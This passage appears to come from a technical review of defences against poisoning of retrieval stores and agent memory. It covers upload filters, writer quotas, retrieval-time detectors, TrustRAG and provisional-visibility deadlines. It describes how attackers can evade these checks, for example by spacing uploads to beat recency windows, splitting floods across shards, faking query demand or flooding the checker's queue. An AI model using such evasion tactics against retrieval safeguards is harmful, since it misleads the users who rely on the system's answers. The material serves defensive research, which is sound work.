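A quota restricts honest writers as much as attackers. If a filter could recognise a flood by inspecting the entries, the operator could block the flood and let everybody else upload freely. Researchers have tried this at upload, before anyone has asked a question, and at query time, when the system knows which entries the retriever has picked. Another approach limits how long an entry can stay searchable before its check finishes.

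### Filters at upload

Pathak and Sharma first tested their flood against a filter of their own design. The filter keeps a list of reference questions, 5,570 in the main tests, and rejects any document that would appear in the top ten results for too many of them. This catches hubs, but the filter accepts a document aimed at one question because it appears in few results.

Pathak and Sharma then added checks on whole batches of uploads. One, a burst statistic, measures how similar the documents in a batch are to one another. Set to flag only 1% of honest bulk uploads about a single topic, it caught every flood of near-identical entries. More varied floods went undetected and took the whole top ten. Another check counts how many reference questions the documents in a batch have in common. With all the checks running, the attacker's best flood held 4.5 of the ten places on average. Allowing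 up to 10% false alarms didn't lower that number. On a second store of general web pages, the attacker held 7.8 places.

Those checks use only embeddings. A perplexity filter checks the text and rejects passages to which a language model assigns a low probability. It catches garbled text, but it flagged none of Pathak and Sharma's fluent attack documents, which had a median perplexity of 33, compared with 41 for honest documents. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, a perplexity filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions only from 62% to 60%. Li and colleagues found that filtering worked against some versions of the Black-Hole attack, which uses hubs, but failed against others.

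### A limit on what upload filters can do

Pathak and Sharma argue that cleverer statistics would not solve the problem. They consider every filter that decides from the embeddings of a batch and the reference questions, and compare attack batches with honest batches of the same size. For any such filter,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(attack batches, honest batches)

Total-variation (TV) distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. It is 0 if attackers and honest writers produce every kind of batch equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same kind. For a fixed list of outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

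Suppose a filter can tell only whether the documents in a batch are tightly or loosely grouped, with these invented frequencies:

| Batch | Attackers | Honest writers |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 70% | 40% |
| Loose | 30% | 60% |

The total variation distance between attacks and honest uploads is ½ × (|0.70 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.60|) = 0.30. A filter that flags every tight batch catches 70% of attacks and raises false alarms on 40% of honest uploads. That gap of 30 percentage points is the largest that any filter that looks only at tightness can achieve. An operator who tolerates false alarms on only 1% of honest uploads can flag one in forty tight batches, which catches 1.75% of attacks.

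The inequality is a standard fact about telling two distributions apart, and it holds for any distance between them. If the distance is 1, the inequality rules nothing out, so the case against upload filters depends on evidence that the distance is close to 0.

The inequality also applies only to filters that work from embeddings and reference questions, a narrower set than the paper's summary suggests. It would not cover a language model that compared a new returns page with the existing one and detected that the return period was 90 days in one and 30 in the other. The perplexity filter is the only filter Pathak and Sharma tested that works from the text itself.

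### How often honest uploads look like attacks

Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attack and honest batches, using every measurement they thought an upload filter could make. The classifier separated the two perfectly, even when the honest batches covered niche topics that few reference questions touched.

Pathak and Sharma then made the comparison harder by taking batches of real documents on one topic and moving their embeddings to the kind of region the attack must occupy, away from most reference questions. The classifier could not tell these batches from attacks. When they included the batches among the honest uploads and allowed 1% false alarms overall, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the look-alikes.

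Nobody had uploaded those look-alikes. Pathak and Sharma say that a legitimate writer with niche content would produce similar batches, but they don't measure how often this happens, and the result depends heavily on that frequency.

In a simple model, a share s of honest batches look exactly like attacks, and the filter correctly passes all other honest batches. The filter must treat attacks and look-alikes the same way, so if it flags a fraction f of both, it catches a fraction f of attacks and raises false alarms on a fraction s × f of honest batches. If false alarms are limited to 1% of honest batches, the filter can catch at most a fraction 1% / s of attacks.

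| Share of honest batches that look like attacks | Most attacks caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

The measured 4.2% is consistent with about a quarter of honest uploads being look-alikes. If only 1% were, the same classifier could catch nearly every flood of this kind.

The true share probably varies a lot between stores, because a university library adds new subjects all the time and a shop's help pages rarely do. The hydrologist's first papers on the aquifer, for example, would fall in a region that no reference question covers.

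Pathak and Sharma also treat their classifier's failure as close to a ceiling on what any upload filter can do, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports. A successful classifier shows that the distance is at least a certain size, but a failed one doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might find a difference.

### Writer identity and the honest bulk uploader

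The inequality doesn't apply to a quota, because a quota uses the writer's identity, which embeddings don't contain. Two batches can have identical embeddings even if one comes from a single writer and the other from ten.

A flat quota does not distinguish attackers from honest writers. If one of each starts with an empty account and uploads ten entries, the quota treats them the same, so its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate is zero. It works by limiting how much anyone can add, so it also blocks honest bulk uploads. Under a cap of 24, the hydrologist could store only one paper out of thirty. An upload filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would be a far less disruptive defence for honest writers, if it could catch the attacks.

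Identity becomes more useful when the operator gives different writers different quotas. The university could allow 720 entries from a hydrologist on its staff but only nine from an account created yesterday, which is one too few to fill a top ten. This separates attackers from honest writers to the extent that verified writers attack less often, and the operator can't find out whether they do by measuring embeddings.

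### Watching which questions retrieve new entries

Pathak and Sharma's alternative is a detector that runs after retrieval. For each question, it checks how many of the top ten entries are recent and how many different questions have retrieved the same group of new entries. An honest upload on a new topic should appear in the results for various questions about that topic, while a flood aimed at one question should appear for few others.

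In a test on 300 honest uploads about new topics and floods against 300 questions, the detector caught every flood with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also correctly ignored 714 ordinary questions that had retrieved the honest new material. If the 300 floods count as independent trials, catching all of them is consistent with a true detection rate of about 99% or more, but only for floods that aren't designed to evade the detector.

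Pathak and Sharma list four ways in which an attacker could adapt:

- aiming at a popular question and accepting fewer places
- spreading the entries over several questions that people do ask
- adding entries slowly, so that they no longer count as recent
- sending questions to the system to create the appearance of demand

The margin in the test may also have been small. If each of the 714 questions matched one honest upload, the average upload matched only about 2.4 questions.

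The detector could also mistake an honest upload with a tiny audience for a flood. If only one student ever asks about the aquifer, the hydrologist's papers are recent entries that one question retrieves, just like a flood. The detector also needs a record of past retrievals, which Pathak and Sharma describe it as checking periodically. Customers who ask before the next check could still get the planted answer.

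#### A rate limit can hide a flood from the detector

Because of the third weakness, a quota can help a flood evade the detector. Pathak and Sharma did not test the two together, but this follows from how the detector works. Under the rate limit in the earlier example, with two entries at the start and two more each day, an attacker needs four days to add ten entries. If the detector treats only the last day's entries as recent, then by the time the tenth entry arrives, most of the flood counts as established content. Without the rate limit, an impatient attacker might have added all ten at once and triggered the detector.

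To have the whole flood in view when it is complete, the detector's window has to be at least as long as the rate limit makes the flood take. With a burst of b entries and r more per day, that is

(k − b) / r days

or four days in this example. If the limit were one entry a week, the window would have to be nine weeks, and much of the honest content in a busy store would count as recent.

Removing the rate limit wouldn't fix the detector, because a patient attacker can wait for the detector's window to pass even when there is no limit. But an operator who runs both should set them together. A standing cap limits the total number of entries, so unlike a rate limit, it gives the attacker no reason to spread them out.

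### Floods split across shards

Large stores usually split their entries among several machines or partitions, called shards. If each shard checks only its own uploads for bursts, a flood of ten entries spread over ten shards looks like ten unrelated uploads. Pathak and Sharma found that their batch checks stopped working once no shard received more than one of the attacker's entries.

The attacker might not have to arrange for the entries to land on different shards. If a store assigned entries at random to 100 shards, ten entries would all land on different ones about 63% of the time.

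Fixing the burst check requires checking recent uploads across the whole store, which Pathak and Sharma leave to future work. A quota has a similar weakness if each shard counts separately, since a cap of two per shard becomes a cap of 200 across 100 shards. This is simpler to fix, though, because the shards only have to share a running count for each writer rather than compare embeddings.

### Grouping the retrieved passages: TrustRAG

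A defence can also look for a flood among the passages retrieved for a question. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does this in two stages. The first stage divides the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and discards a cluster that is suspiciously tight. A check on shared wording is meant to stop it from discarding legitimate passages that share a cluster with a planted one. In the second stage, the language model writes what it can about the question from its training alone, compares this with the remaining passages, drops those that conflict, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable. The whole defence takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

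Clustering needs several planted passages to be effective. With one planted passage among five, Zhou and colleagues found that clustering alone left PoisonedRAG's success rate at 50% on Natural Questions with a small Llama model. Adding the second stage reduced it to 9%. With three planted passages, clustering alone reduced it to 3%. A strict quota and a clustering filter therefore overlap less than they might seem to, because a cap of one passage leaves no group for the filter to detect.

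The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tested TrustRAG against seven attacks that try to plant a chosen answer. The ranges below cover all seven.

| Question set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TrustRAG | Accuracy under attack, TrustRAG | Accuracy of ordinary RAG, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 51–97% | 3–6% | 68–72% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 79–100% | 6–9% | 56–61% | 92% |
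| MS MARCO | 63–96% | 7–11% | 76–80% | 92% |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia articles) | 89–100% | 2–7% | 47–53% | 93% |

TrustRAG lowered these success rates more consistently than any other defence in the benchmark. But many answers were still wrong, partly because its filter also removes legitimate passages. The benchmark's Phantom attack failed to get any of its texts into the results, so every passage retrieved in those runs was legitimate. TrustRAG still discarded between 26% and 50% of them, depending on the question set, and Zhang and colleagues found in its logs that it often removed all five passages retrieved for a question.

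The problem was worse in stores with extra correct texts added. On the medium expansion of Natural Questions, TrustRAG discarded between 78% and 100% of honest passages. On the large expansion of SQuAD, the PoisonedRAG attack barely affected ordinary RAG, which still answered 89% of questions correctly. With TrustRAG switched on, accuracy was 53%. These figures probably overstate the harm in a natural store, because a language model wrote the extra texts and began each one with the question, which made them unusually alike. But the hydrologist's passages would also be alike, so TrustRAG could discard all of them when the student asks about the aquifer.

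#### When every retrieved passage is planted

Zhou and colleagues also tested TrustRAG when all the retrieved passages were planted. The defence did not fail by the usual measure, since the attack succeeded only 2% to 5% of the time, compared with 97% to 99% without a defence. Accuracy was 83% on Natural Questions, 87% on MS MARCO and 67% on HotpotQA.

But no correct passage was left to find, so the right answers must have come largely from what the model learned in training. This is possible because the question sets ask about public facts. The same model answered 70% of the Natural Questions queries correctly with no retrieved text.

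A model has no internal knowledge of a shop's returns policy. If a flood fills the results and TrustRAG discards all of it, the chatbot can at best reply that it has no answer. If the clustering leaves even one planted page, the model has nothing to compare it with. TrustRAG is therefore weakest for private or very recent facts, which are the main reason to use retrieval. A read-time cap would at least leave some places in the results for other writers' passages.

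### Limiting how long unchecked entries stay visible

All these checks take time. For stores that publish new entries before the checks finish, Xu and colleagues propose a compromise they call bounded provisional visibility:

1. A new entry becomes searchable at once, with a provisional label and a deadline.
2. If it passes the check before the deadline, it becomes trusted and stays visible.
3. If the deadline arrives first, the system hides the entry.
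4. An entry that passes late becomes visible again, this time as trusted.

The part of the system that enforces deadlines runs separately from the checker, so a long queue of unchecked entries does not delay it. The result is a limit on exposure:

time visible while unchecked ≤ deadline + time needed to hide the entry

In one database configuration, hiding an entry took at most about 0.43 seconds in 95% of cases, which can add more than 40% to a one-second deadline.

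Xu and colleagues tested the idea on 600 newsgroup posts and six poisoned passages, with five results per question. With a backlog at the checker and no deadline, users' questions retrieved poisoned passages 34 times in the median run. A one-second deadline cut this to 7. When the checker kept up, the count was 3 with or without the deadline. Exposure rose roughly in proportion to the deadline, from 1 poisoned retrieval at 0.15 seconds to 14 at two seconds.

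Checking every entry before publishing it brought the count to zero. Clean entries then took 0.62 seconds to appear when the checker kept up and 6.3 seconds when it fell behind. The provisional scheme published them in 3 milliseconds, but it interrupted access to them later. When the checker fell behind, all six tracked clean entries expired before it reached them, and those that came back had typically been missing for 5.3 seconds.

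A six-second delay hardly matters for a shop's help pages, so checking first is better there. The provisional scheme makes more sense for live news or alerts, or when a check takes hours because a person has to do it.

A deadline limits how long poison is visible, but not how much harm it does in that time. In this test the poison displaced about one clean result in five, so a flood that took every place in the results would do more damage in the same second. An attacker could also create the backlog by uploading a lot of material, making honest entries expire while they wait. A rate limit on each writer would help by keeping the queue short.

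#### When the checker makes mistakes

The counts above assume a checker that is always right. Xu and colleagues also built a real one, which recognised 125 of the 128 poisoned passages of the type it was designed for but only 4 of the 64 of another type. It wrongly refused 65 of 320 clean passages, about one in five. Poisoned passages that passed the check became trusted, so the deadline no longer applied to them and they stayed visible until the end of the test.

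If an operator later discovers such a mistake, the labels that Xu and colleagues attach to each entry make a recall possible, but a broad recall also removes clean entries. In their test, withdrawing everything from the same source removed all the poison and about 83% of the clean entries. Withdrawing only the affected upload batch removed about 43% of the clean entries. Withdrawing exact items removed none, but it requires knowing exactly which entries are bad.

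### What checks cost when nobody is attacking

Most traffic is legitimate, so a small drawback on every question can outweigh a rare benefit. *The Price of Safety* measured this for agent memory, using five long conversations that contained no attack. Each run had 750 turns and 255 questions, and each defence ran three times.

A filter for suspicious phrases never triggered. A check on where each turn came from didn't trigger either, but it couldn't have, because the conversations had no origin labels. A language model that screened each turn before the agent stored anything blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%).

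A check at read time interfered more often. It used a language model to judge whether to trust each retrieved memory, without showing the model the question or the memory's source conversation. The check dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, but because the same memory could be dropped again for later questions, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An outside annotator and the author reviewed 50 of these removals and found only two justified. Of the other 48, 26 had removed something relevant to the question.

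Even so, none of the defences had a detectable effect on accuracy. With the read-time check, accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8). Only 3 of the 26 relevant memories in the audit determined whether an answer was right or wrong. But the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. Running all four defences together increased token use by 4.5%.

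An earlier version of the study reported that the read-time check reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. About two-thirds of that drop came from accidentally comparing two different language models, which is a reason for caution about small accuracy losses reported for other defences.

The study did not test a quota, but its records allow an estimate of how restrictive one could be. Without any defence, the agent stored 162 to 253 memories from each 150-turn stretch of conversation. If two speakers had each been allowed 24 entries, the store would have refused 70% to 81% of those memories, all of them honest.
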